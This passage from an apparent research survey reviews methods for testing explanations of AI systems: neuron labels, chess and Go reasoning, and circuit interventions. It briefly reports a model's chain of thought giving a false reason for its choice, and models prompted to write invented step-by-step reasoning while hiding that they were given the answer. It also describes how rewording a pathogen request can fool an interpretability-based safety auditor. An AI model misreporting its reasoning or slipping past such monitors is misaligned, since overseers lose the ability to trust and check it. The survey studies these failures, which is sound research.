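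A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activity, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. OpenAI's announcement of the same name reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that some neurons may stand for concepts that people have no words for, so a low score could come from a concept gap or a bad label.

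A high score did not guarantee that a label was accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing things that fitted each label, and searched a large body of text for whatever else activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64 percent of the things that fitted their labels, and only 50 percent of the things they responded to fitted the labels. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia.

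The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts, five with high activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 100 does, there is about a 95 percent chance (0.99⁵) that none of the five contains it, so the label will probably get a perfect score although half of it is wrong.

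Researchers now mostly label features, which are patterns across many neurons that a second network extracts. They also use a simpler test called fuzzing, which marks some words in an excerpt and asks a language model whether they fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that this test is easy to pass without any label. The software that builds the test marks an average of 3.6 words in excerpts that don't fit and 1.9 in those that do. A rule that only counted marks, given how many the non-fitting excerpts carried, was right 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.8 percent for language models that read the labels. Another rule, which inferred the difference from the marks alone, reached 90 percent on new features.

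The labels do contain information. Chen removed these clues by using ordinary stretches of text. One scorer's predictions then had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right label, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. The difference between these correlations is better evidence for a label than a high score alone, for the same reason that Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy achieved without an explanation.

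Chen did not find that the clues had changed any published ranking of features or methods. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate reason to distrust rankings. For the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of excerpts accounted for 59 percent of the variation in prediction scores, while the method used to find the features accounted for less than 7 percent. The ten best-scoring features in one random draw of excerpts overlapped with the ten best in another no more than would be expected by chance.

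### When the predictor is weaker than the system

All of these systems did things people can do, such as sorting texts or answering general questions. The test is harder to interpret when a system is superhuman at its task, because a true explanation may not help a weak predictor.

Suppose a predictor is right in a share *b* of cases without an explanation. It then receives an explanation that is true and complete, but it has the skill to apply it in only a share *q* of cases, and guesses as before in the others. If those cases are no easier than the rest, its accuracy becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and

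normalised gain = [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b* − *b*] / (1 − *b*) = *q*.

The score depends on both the explanation and the predictor, so a low score alone isn't enough to tell which one is the problem. An explanation would score 10 percent if it were perfect but the predictor could apply it to only one case in ten, or if the predictor always applied it correctly but it covered only one case in ten.

AlphaZero was right to provoke a pawn move to h6 because it made a later queen sacrifice work. A club player could accept this explanation without knowing in which other positions the sacrifice works, so it would not help the player predict AlphaZero's moves. Stockfish could work out those positions, but it could probably also predict many of AlphaZero's moves without an explanation. Even if the explanation did help Stockfish, it might not help people.

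Researchers could first test the predictor on a simpler system whose rule they know completely. If it can't use a true statement of that rule, it is too weak for testing explanations of harder systems. Passing wouldn't prove that the predictor is strong enough for AlphaZero, but failing would explain why an explanation didn't improve its predictions.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the predictor. Any decent player can predict many chess moves, such as recapturing a piece, so you can't learn much from average accuracy over ordinary positions about the few in which the engine plays better than people do. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the system makes mistakes, because a predictor can't get those right just by knowing the correct answer. For a superhuman system, the equivalent would be cases in which it departs from what experts expect.

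That still leaves out factors that nobody knows to look for. If predictors would otherwise be guessing at random, the two-factor account that fails in 3 percent of cases has a normalised gain of 94 percent, yet it is wrong every time the third factor appears. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that such an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Karvonen and colleagues add that anyone able to run the test could run the system on the changed input instead of consulting an explanation. People need explanations most for cases they can't run or haven't thought of, and the test is a good guide to those only if they resemble the cases it includes.

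Accurate predictions don't show that an explanation names the cause, because a factor that always accompanies the cause predicts just as well. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons with high-scoring labels passed the named concepts on to the model's answers.

One of CHIVE's investigations shows that an explanation can predict a system's choices in some cases and fail in others. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. Someone who believed this would predict the choice correctly for any list that began with that show. But when CHIVE moved *Phineas and Ferb* from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as popular.

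## Do the stated reasons hold in new positions? Tests against game engines

Qwen3-8B's stated reason for choosing *Phineas and Ferb* fitted the original list but failed once the order changed. Researchers can test a reason for a chess move in a similar way, by checking whether it holds in positions other than those used to write it. Chess and Go suit this test because engines play far better than people and can assess any new position within moments. Their assessments are more reliable than any human judge's, though they are proofs only where an endgame table covers the position.

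If someone attributes a good move to pressure on the enemy king, a computer can look for such pressure in many other positions and compare the results with the engine's assessments. The result doesn't depend on whether people find the explanation convincing. It also doesn't depend on a predictor's skill in applying the explanation, which is a weakness of simulatability tests.

### Turning a reason into a yes-or-no test

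To score explanations, Press and Golubev express each reason as a motif, a short program that returns yes or no to a question about a position, such as "Is the player to move ahead in material?" A good motif should distinguish positions that follow the best move from positions that follow a weaker one.

They took 100 starting positions from master games. In each, Stockfish 18 rated the best move as giving an advantage worth 0.75 to 1.25 pawns, and the alternative was at least 0.75 pawns worse. They then used Stockfish to generate three groups of later positions:

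- Positives follow the best move and keep the advantage.
- Negatives follow the weaker move.
- Nearby negatives also follow the best move, but the same player later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.

A nearby negative can look almost the same as a position that keeps the advantage, because their lines differ only in each side's last move.

The language model sees four positives and four negatives and proposes up to three motifs. Press and Golubev then run each motif on eight new positions from each group. The model never sees a nearby negative. The generalisation score is the lowest of the three accuracies:

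score = min(share of positives answered "yes", share of negatives answered "no", share of nearby negatives answered "no").

In one example, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the weaker move is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true and easy to understand, but it isn't why the best move is good. It is true in the positives and false in the negatives, but the pawn is still on d6 in a nearby negative, where the advantage has gone. If this happened in all eight nearby negatives, the accuracies would be 8/8, 8/8 and 0/8. Their average would be 67 percent, but the score would be 0.

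### Brittle reasons and better ones

Eight language models scored an average of only 0.079 when Press and Golubev asked them for motifs directly. Many of their motifs described incidental details. Anthropic's Fable 5 proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, and Opus 5 proposed that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Both motifs fitted the examples but were also true in every nearby negative, so they scored 0. For another position, Opus 5 scored 0.875 by proposing that White had a pawn past the middle of the board while Black had no bishops or knights on White's side.

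Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the model find general motifs before explaining any move. The model proposes one motif in each of 100 rounds. A program measures how often the motif is true in 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better and in 100,000 where that player is clearly worse. For example, the player to move was ahead in material in 61.5 percent of the better positions and 5.5 percent of the worse ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two frequencies differ by more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain a move, it selects up to three motifs that fit the example positions.

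This raised the average score to 0.235. Fable 5 improved the most, from 0.031 to 0.296. The method also raised every model's score in Go, where the engine KataGo assessed the positions.

| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
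| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.141 | 0.299 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.141 | 0.274 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.051 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.264 |

BinProp had a large advantage in this comparison because it could use 200,000 positions that Stockfish had already assessed. In draughts, seven models improved with BinProp, but Fable 5's score fell from 0.355 to 0.241. DeepSeek's gain in chess may be due to chance.

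Even the best chess score is low. Random guessing would average about 0.35. It would be right about half the time in each of the three groups, but the score is the lowest of the three results, which is usually somewhat below half. Real motifs can score lower than random guessing because they tend to classify a positive and a nearby negative the same way, so one of the two is wrong.

A coin toss would be useless for choosing moves, however. Press and Golubev show that motifs with higher scores are more useful for this. They built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and had each evaluator choose between a continuation of Stockfish's best move and a continuation of a weaker move. Evaluators built from sets with higher average scores tended to agree with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66).

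### Many points but not the key point

BinProp is better at finding motifs that accompany an advantage than at identifying which one matters in a given position. Using four models, Press and Golubev found that a random choice among the motifs that fitted the examples scored about as well as BinProp's ranking.

Better motifs were sometimes available. Picking the best one for each position with hindsight, from all eight models' selections, gave an average of 0.660. But picking with hindsight inflates the average for any large collection, and the best of 24 coin-tossing rules would average about 0.6.

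The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, co-author of a book on AlphaZero's games, described a similar problem in a 2022 interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*. DecodeChess, a program that puts Stockfish's analysis into words, gave him one very good insight and about fifty irrelevant ones. He said engines could bring out "the key points of a position but never the actual key point itself". Sadler instead, in effect, tests reasons in new positions by hand. He has engines play many games from a position under different conditions and looks for advice that holds across them, such as exchanging queens.

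A motif can also score well by combining many ideas. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several. One, for positions with level material, covers piece mobility, pressure on the enemy king, passed pawns, open files, the king's shelter and the bishop pair. A reader who learns that this motif is true still doesn't know which of these made the move good. Opus 5 scored almost as well although two thirds of its motifs focus on a single idea, so high scores don't seem to require combining ideas.

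The scores apply to the programs, not to the text that people read. After BinProp chooses a motif, a script turns the facts that made it true into sentences, and a language model rewrites them. The script checks details such as piece locations, but an omission in the final text would not lower the score.

### What titled players preferred

Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players, none of them grandmasters, to judge the explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations by the same model, one produced with BinProp and one by asking the model directly. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better than the other, without knowing the methods or scores.

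| Choices included | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All 232 | 59.9% (48.5–70.9) | 60.8% (49.8–71.5) |
| 133 on questions with at least 75% agreement | 66.9% (49.6–82.8) | 68.4% (51.4–84.0) |
| 71 on questions with unanimous answers | 74.6% (48.4–94.7) | 77.5% (52.9–95.2) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. Across all 232 choices, both intervals include 50 percent, so the players may have had no real preference. Two players who answered the same question agreed only 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

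The players' choices did follow the scores more closely when the difference was large. On questions with at least 75 percent agreement, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 76.9 percent of the time if the scores differed by 0.75 or more. Almost a quarter of the time, they still chose an explanation that had done far worse in new positions.

Expert approval is therefore a noisy measure of whether a reason generalises. In the engine test, BinProp's average gain was 15.7 percentage points, with an interval of 13.5 to 17.9, but the players' votes did not establish that BinProp was better. The players may still have been right, since they judged the finished text and may have valued clarity or a useful lesson, which the engine score doesn't measure.

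### Checking commentary claim by claim

Language models can be worse judges than experts. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, examined GCC-Eval, a method that asks a language model to rate chess commentary with the help of reference comments and engine analysis. It gave high marks for relevance to 96.9 percent of GPT-5.4's comments, and to the same percentage of those in which at least half the checked claims were wrong, so the relevance ratings did not distinguish these flawed comments from the rest.

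Hebbar and colleagues' alternative, ACT-Eval, splits a comment into small claims and has GPT-5.4 check them with chess software. One comment claimed that moving the queen to e4 centralised it, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an advance along the e-file. Only the first claim was true. The queen did not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

Six language models were tested on 325 moves. Without chess tools, their share of false claims ranged from 10.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.5 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B. Access to tools reduced GPT-5.4's share from 22.0 to 9.2 percent.

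But fewer false claims did not necessarily mean fewer omissions. For 125 of the moves, the team had a list of the main ideas in expert commentary. GPT-5.4 covered about 44 percent of these ideas with or without tools. Claude Opus 4.7 with tools covered the most, 58.3 percent. Taking the best comment on each position would have raised coverage to 83.1 percent, so different models evidently omit different ideas.

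The checker clearly misses some errors. Four experienced players agreed with 83 to 94 percent of its rejections but only 14 to 57 percent of its acceptances. The second range is rough because the sample contained just 15 accepted claims.

The coverage measure is also limited for superhuman play, because its lists contain only ideas that human experts had noticed. If an engine's move depended on something people have no concept for, a comment could cover the whole list and still omit the reason for the move. Press and Golubev's test doesn't need such a list, but a language model still has to produce the right motif.

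### Can another player carry out the plan?

An explanation may help a player even if it can't be reduced to a yes-or-no property. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had a language model describe an engine's strategy for a chess puzzle, including its answers to several replies by the opponent. Another player then tried to solve the puzzle using the description. They scored the player by converting Stockfish's assessment of the final position into a chance of winning.

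In the easier version of the test, the opponent always plays the engine's top choice. In the harder version, the opponent plays whichever of its three best replies the player handles worst at each turn. Thirty university students and OpenAI's o3 tried 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics, with the book's explanations, descriptions written by o3, or no help.

| Player and test | No help | Book's explanation | o3's description | Best possible |
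|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, top reply only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Students, worst of three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |
| o3, top reply only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| o3, worst of three replies | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.722 |

The descriptions raised the students' scores by 0.152 when the opponent played the expected moves, but by only half as much in the harder test. A description can therefore convey the main line but omit what to do when the opponent deviates. In the harder test, the same descriptions closed 69 percent of the gap to the best possible score for o3, but only 27 percent for the students. As with simulatability, how much an explanation helps a language model is a poor guide to how much it will help people.

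In a separate set of 100 puzzles, naming the concept did not improve o3's score. It scored 0.622 with no help and 0.611 with only keywords such as "fork". It scored 0.813 with a description based on the engine's lines and 0.851 with the lines themselves. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words is useful but loses information, although o3 also scored 0.851 with a revised version of the descriptions.

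Press and Golubev adapted this method for their own test, with Fable 5 writing the plans, and it scored only 0.024. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a plan such as "if the king moves to the corner, bring the rook" sets out what a player should do but doesn't describe a property that every good position should have and every bad one should lack. A low generalisation score can therefore reflect an explanation's form as well as its quality.

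### Models that play and explain

Some researchers train a language model to play well and explain its own moves. In Go, such a model's explanations can be much weaker than its moves. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained LoGos, which performs at about the level of human professionals. Top amateurs reviewed 226 of its answers and judged 218 of the moves correct, but only 125 of the explanations. They judged another 61 explanations ambiguous and 40 wrong.

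The ambiguous explanations used phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which fits many opening moves and so explains little about any of them. Of the 40 wrong explanations, 37 accompanied correct moves, so a correct move is weak evidence that the reason given for it is right.

In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested whether a version of LoGos applies the basic term *atari* correctly. A move gives atari if it leaves an enemy group with only one adjacent empty point, so that the group can be captured next turn. They made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of a single stone, so that the same move gave atari in one position but not the other. LoGos labelled both positions correctly in only 14.6 percent of pairs, and in 58.1 percent it reported atari in both.

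This applies the idea behind nearby negatives to a single word. KataGo rated the move about as good as the best alternative when it gave atari, but nearly losing when it didn't. LoGos clearly preferred one of the two moves in only about a tenth of cases. In those cases, it chose the bad move 90.8 percent of the time when it wrongly reported atari, and 50 percent of the time when it correctly reported no atari. The study doesn't establish that the label caused the choice.

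Bhaskar and colleagues' QUEEN connects a language model to the Leela chess network. In each round of training, QUEEN generated explanations of the positions after several candidate moves, and another model merged them into an explanation of the original position. The researchers kept a merged explanation only if its line of moves passed a check against Stockfish, but they had no similar check on the chess concepts in the text.

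Seven rounds of training raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of concepts and its own explanations 3.61. A model may favour its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN is weak at using concepts and suggest that false claims about them can pass from one round to the next. The training improved the moves, which the researchers could check, much more reliably than the reasons.

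The researchers also tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's move and adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a move other than Leela's top-ranked one 53.8 percent of the time. QUEEN wasn't simply copying Leela in those cases, but this doesn't show that the written reasons determined its choices.

### Why a move is good and how the engine chose it

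A reason can pass all of these tests without describing how the engine chose the move. Press and Golubev acknowledge this about their score, and their explanation of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is an example. It cites three motifs that are true after the move but not after three alternatives. The continuations come from KataGo, a different program, and nothing in the explanation comes from AlphaGo's own computation.

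Knowing the terms in an engine's formula wouldn't show why it chose a move either. Sadler said that in older versions of Stockfish, many of the hand-written formula's initial assessments were wrong, and the search then corrected them. A motif about material could exactly match a term in such a formula even if the engine chose the move because of a position many moves later.

Training can also produce a convincing account of a discovery that never happened. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash Stockfish's solutions to chess puzzles. They told it to write as if it were working out each answer and never to mention that it had been given one. The resulting text couldn't record Stockfish's reasoning, because Gemini was given only the winning moves and not the search that found them.

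The invented reasoning was still useful for training. After further training that rewarded correct answers, a small model called C1 solved 48.1 percent of test puzzles, compared with 40.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The reward training helped with beginners' puzzles, but accuracy on the hardest ones fell from 26 to 22 percent. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning did not capture the real logic of the harder puzzles. Scoring C1's moves can't show whether it found them by the steps it wrote down.

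## Does changing the named cause change the output?

An intervention inside a network can show whether the network used a stated step. In the Dallas case, replacing the activity for Texas with the activity for California changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Scores on new chess positions can't provide this evidence because they don't measure the system's own computation. The swap shows that the named step mattered, but other things may have mattered too.

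### What the Texas experiment established

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the steps in a replacement model, a more readable imitation of Claude with 30 million features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts. They grouped related features, such as those for Texas, and traced how the groups affected one another. This gave them hypotheses, which they tested by suppressing groups in Claude itself:

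- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected a group that prompts Claude to name a capital. Claude then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the capital-naming group and left the Texas features mostly unchanged.
- Suppressing the capital-naming group made Claude finish the sentence with something other than a capital.

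The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results. The suppression experiments separate finding the state from naming its capital, which makes the account more convincing than the swap alone would.

Even so, the two-step account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues also found a parallel shortcut that leads towards "Austin" without the intermediate step. They report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Naming a state capital is not a superhuman task, and the other experiments of this kind also use tasks that people can do or check.

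### Removing a cause and isolating it

Researchers call the parts of a network that they think produce a behaviour, together with the connections between them, a circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define two scores for a circuit:

necessity = 1 − (average performance with the circuit disabled / average performance of the intact model)

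sufficiency = average performance with everything else disabled / average performance of the intact model

Disabling a part means replacing its activations with reference values, such as zeros or averages. The two scores can conflict completely. For example, a network's choice might depend on two internal signals, X and Y, which are both on, while an explanation names only X.

| How the signals combine | Disable X | Keep only X |
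|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | The behaviour stops (necessity 1) | The behaviour stops (sufficiency 0) |
| Either is enough | The behaviour continues (necessity 0) | The behaviour continues (sufficiency 1) |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements AND and OR gates, and adds a third kind, the ADDER gate.

If both signals are needed, an explanation that names only one of them still passes the necessity test. Evidence of completeness therefore comes from a high sufficiency score, not a high necessity score, because sufficiency shows that nothing else was needed to produce the behaviour on the inputs tested.

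Necessity tests are often easy to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that disabling the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44 percent in the other six. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in four language models, cutting just 20 connections reduced the measured behaviour to less than a tenth of its normal level. But the circuits that could produce the behaviour by themselves were often large and spread out. An explanation that listed only those 20 connections would pass the necessity test but omit much of what the model needs to produce the behaviour.

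Performance can also fall just because an intervention damages the network. To account for lost capacity, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) subtracts the drop caused by disabling a control set of parts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a task about names in a sentence. Median accuracy was 0.52 after cutting the circuit's connections and 0.98 after cutting the same number of random connections.

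Confusingly, some researchers use "completeness" for a test that removes the circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a circuit is complete if disabling it does as much damage as disabling the whole model. This test would reveal Y if either signal alone were enough, since the behaviour would continue without X, but not if both were needed.

### Running the explanation on its own

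Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early and demanding test of sufficiency. It replaces internal activity with activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the difference shouldn't matter. If "find the state, then its capital" were the full explanation, the Texas activity from a Houston prompt should work as well as the activity from the Dallas prompt. Everything the explanation doesn't mention could come from unrelated prompts. Researchers make all these replacements together and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

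A more recent benchmark uses a simpler version. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, include a task with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They pair each input with a counterfactual input and replace all activity outside the circuit with the activity that the counterfactual input produces. The score is

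*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)],

where *m* measures the model's preference between the answers that are right for the two inputs, and "nothing" means that every part has its counterfactual value. If the preference for the original answer is 3 in the full model, −1 with everything replaced and 2 with only the circuit intact, *f* is 3/4.

Mueller and colleagues calculate *f* for circuits that contain between 0.1 and 100 percent of the connections, so that a method can't score well just by using a convenient circuit size. They summarise the results with two measures, one that rewards high values of *f* and one that penalises any distance from 1. *f* can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out parts that make the right answer less likely. Such a circuit performs better than the model but explains it less well, so the second measure is better for judging completeness.

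Researchers have since competed on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions are unstable. Filtering probably removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove a component that matters only occasionally, which is the kind of factor an explanation is likely to omit.

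The result also depends on what replaces the disabled parts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that small and seemingly reasonable changes to the test often changed the scores significantly. *Circuit Condensation* tested circuits with replacement values from an altered prompt. When it used average values instead, two circuits for a programming task scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92.

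One reason is that activity from a similar prompt still contains the information the two prompts share. If both call for a name, the replaced parts can still indicate that a name comes next. A circuit that passes the test may then explain why the model wrote "Mary" rather than another name, but not why it wrote a name at all. Sufficiency is always relative to such a contrast, just as the reason for a chess move depends on which alternative move it is compared with.

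### Backup paths

An explanation can get a perfect sufficiency score and still omit a cause. If either X or Y is enough to produce a behaviour, an explanation that names only X will pass the test, because the behaviour continues without Y. Language models often contain such backups. Some parts compensate only after another part stops working, which researchers call self-repair.

A stricter test, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe in their work on evaluating explanations, disables the same parts in the circuit and in the full model. For every subset *K* of the circuit *C*, the difference

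|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small, where *M* is the full model and *F* measures performance. With X disabled, the circuit that contains only X stops working but the full model continues, so the test reveals the missing backup. The drawback is the number of subsets. A circuit with 24 parts has almost 17 million, so researchers usually have to settle for a sample.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backups in GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. A circuit with only the primary parts had a mismatch of 0.47 with the full model's response to the same interventions, compared with 0.30 for the circuit from earlier work. The new method identified eight more parts without using labels for which parts were backups, and adding them substantially completed the primary circuit.

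Leaving out a backup doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the model on inputs where both paths agree, but it does matter on inputs where only the backup is active. It also matters to a developer who disables X to stop a dangerous behaviour, because the behaviour will continue.

### When the explanation describes a substitute

The replacement model doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues added "error nodes" for each prompt to make up the difference. These keep the calculation accurate, but nobody can interpret them. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) explains that the replacement model replaces only Claude's multilayer perceptrons, which process each word's information separately. The researchers copied Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and treated them as fixed. The explanation therefore doesn't cover why Claude attended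 to one word rather than another.

A substitute that works well on ordinary text may be less reliable on unusual wording. In an example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), the main features of a request indicate a culture of pathogens. Slightly rewording the request without changing its meaning makes the main features indicate workplace culture instead, and a safety auditor who relied on those features would let the request through.

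The test compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording in five model families. Judging from the reported figures, in the worst-affected layer of GPT-2 about 8 of the 20 stayed in the top 20 when one word was changed to a synonym, and about 2 did after a full rephrasing. For one of the substitutes for Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 15 and 10. The substitutes may not cause all of these changes, since GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed after 21 percent of the single-word replacements.

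Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on how far a substitute's output can differ from the original's across a set of rewordings. Special training reduced this limit by about 90 percent for one GPT-2 layer, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay the same. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends findings about attention from one input to a bounded set of nearby inputs. Both approaches give results for a stated range of cases rather than a single tested prompt, as a claim of completeness requires.

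### Averages that hide failures

The sufficiency score divides one average by another, so errors can cancel out. Suppose the full model scores the right answer 2 points above the wrong one on each of two prompts, while the circuit scores it 4 points above on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Both averages are 2, which gives a perfect sufficiency score of 1, even though the circuit scores the two answers equally on the second prompt.

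Tests can miss rare causes even when no effects cancel out. A circuit that left out *z*, the pattern that reverses 3 percent of the A-or-B system's choices, would still reproduce the other 97 percent. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the share of inputs on which the identified parts have a meaningful effect, and examining the inputs where they don't. This makes failures easier to find, but only among the tested inputs.

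### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs cover every possible input instead of a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. Where the explanation doesn't specify something, the proof has to assume the worst case.

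One way to construct such a proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation says.
2. For each input, calculate a margin by which the idealised network is sure to prefer the right answer.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's preference could differ.
4. Count the input as correct only if the margin is larger than the possible difference.

If the margin is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could be 6, the proof counts the input as wrong, even though the network may get it right.

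Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the ones it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
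|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use all of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but it has to allow for every discrepancy between the explanation and the networks. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

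A poor guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because the proof itself may be weak. Without one algebraic trick, the third proof would have guaranteed only 34.9 percent while using about the same number of operations.

The method hasn't scaled far. The networks in this study had a single layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate compact proofs automatically from features, so that people wouldn't have to write one by hand for every model. The paper obtained informative limits within single layers of a small story-writing model with 33 million weights, but none for the model as a whole. It describes the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

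The main obstacle is that possible errors compound from layer to layer. If each layer could double the error it receives and add 1 unit of its own, the proof would have to allow for 1,023 units after ten layers. The real errors might mostly cancel, but the proof can't rely on that unless someone can explain why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand.

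### Choosing between explanations that pass

Two explanations can both fit the results of an intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose choosing between them by their "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They first require an explanation to identify a chain of causes inside the network and to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Among explanations that meet these conditions, they give most weight to three virtues:

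- **Simplicity**, which can mean few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation.
- **Fruitfulness**, the probability that the explanation gives to data that were not available when someone devised it.
- **Being hard to vary**, which means that small changes to the explanation make it worse. The measure is log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the known data.

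The A-or-B system shows how the last two work. With 1,000 known cases, an account that names only the two factors leaves about 194 bits of uncertainty about the choices. Listing the 30 exceptions by number would remove that uncertainty, but the list would take about 190 bits, so the overall gain would be negligible. The list would also be useless for new cases. If someone could describe *z* in 50 bits, that description would remove the same uncertainty and also apply to new cases. Both additions match every known choice, but only the description of *z* explains the exceptions well.

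Researchers have studied small networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and give the result of doing one after the other. One earlier explanation of how they do this was that each neuron treats certain families of rearrangements, called cosets, alike. Interventions gave results consistent with this explanation. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results also appeared to support it.

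Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller explanation, in which the neurons work together through small symmetric sets of vectors. It accounts for the coset pattern and a second pattern that other researchers had found. It also explains why networks learn one kind of internal representation much more often than another of the same dimension. The common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the new explanation does better on unification, or connecting separate observations.

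The new explanation also produced much better proofs. Proofs based on the coset explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0 percent for any of the 100 networks the team trained. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, and took about a third as long as checking every input. The average guarantee was 50.4 percent, but most were close to either 0 or 100 percent. When the researchers examined the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many worked differently from the explanation.

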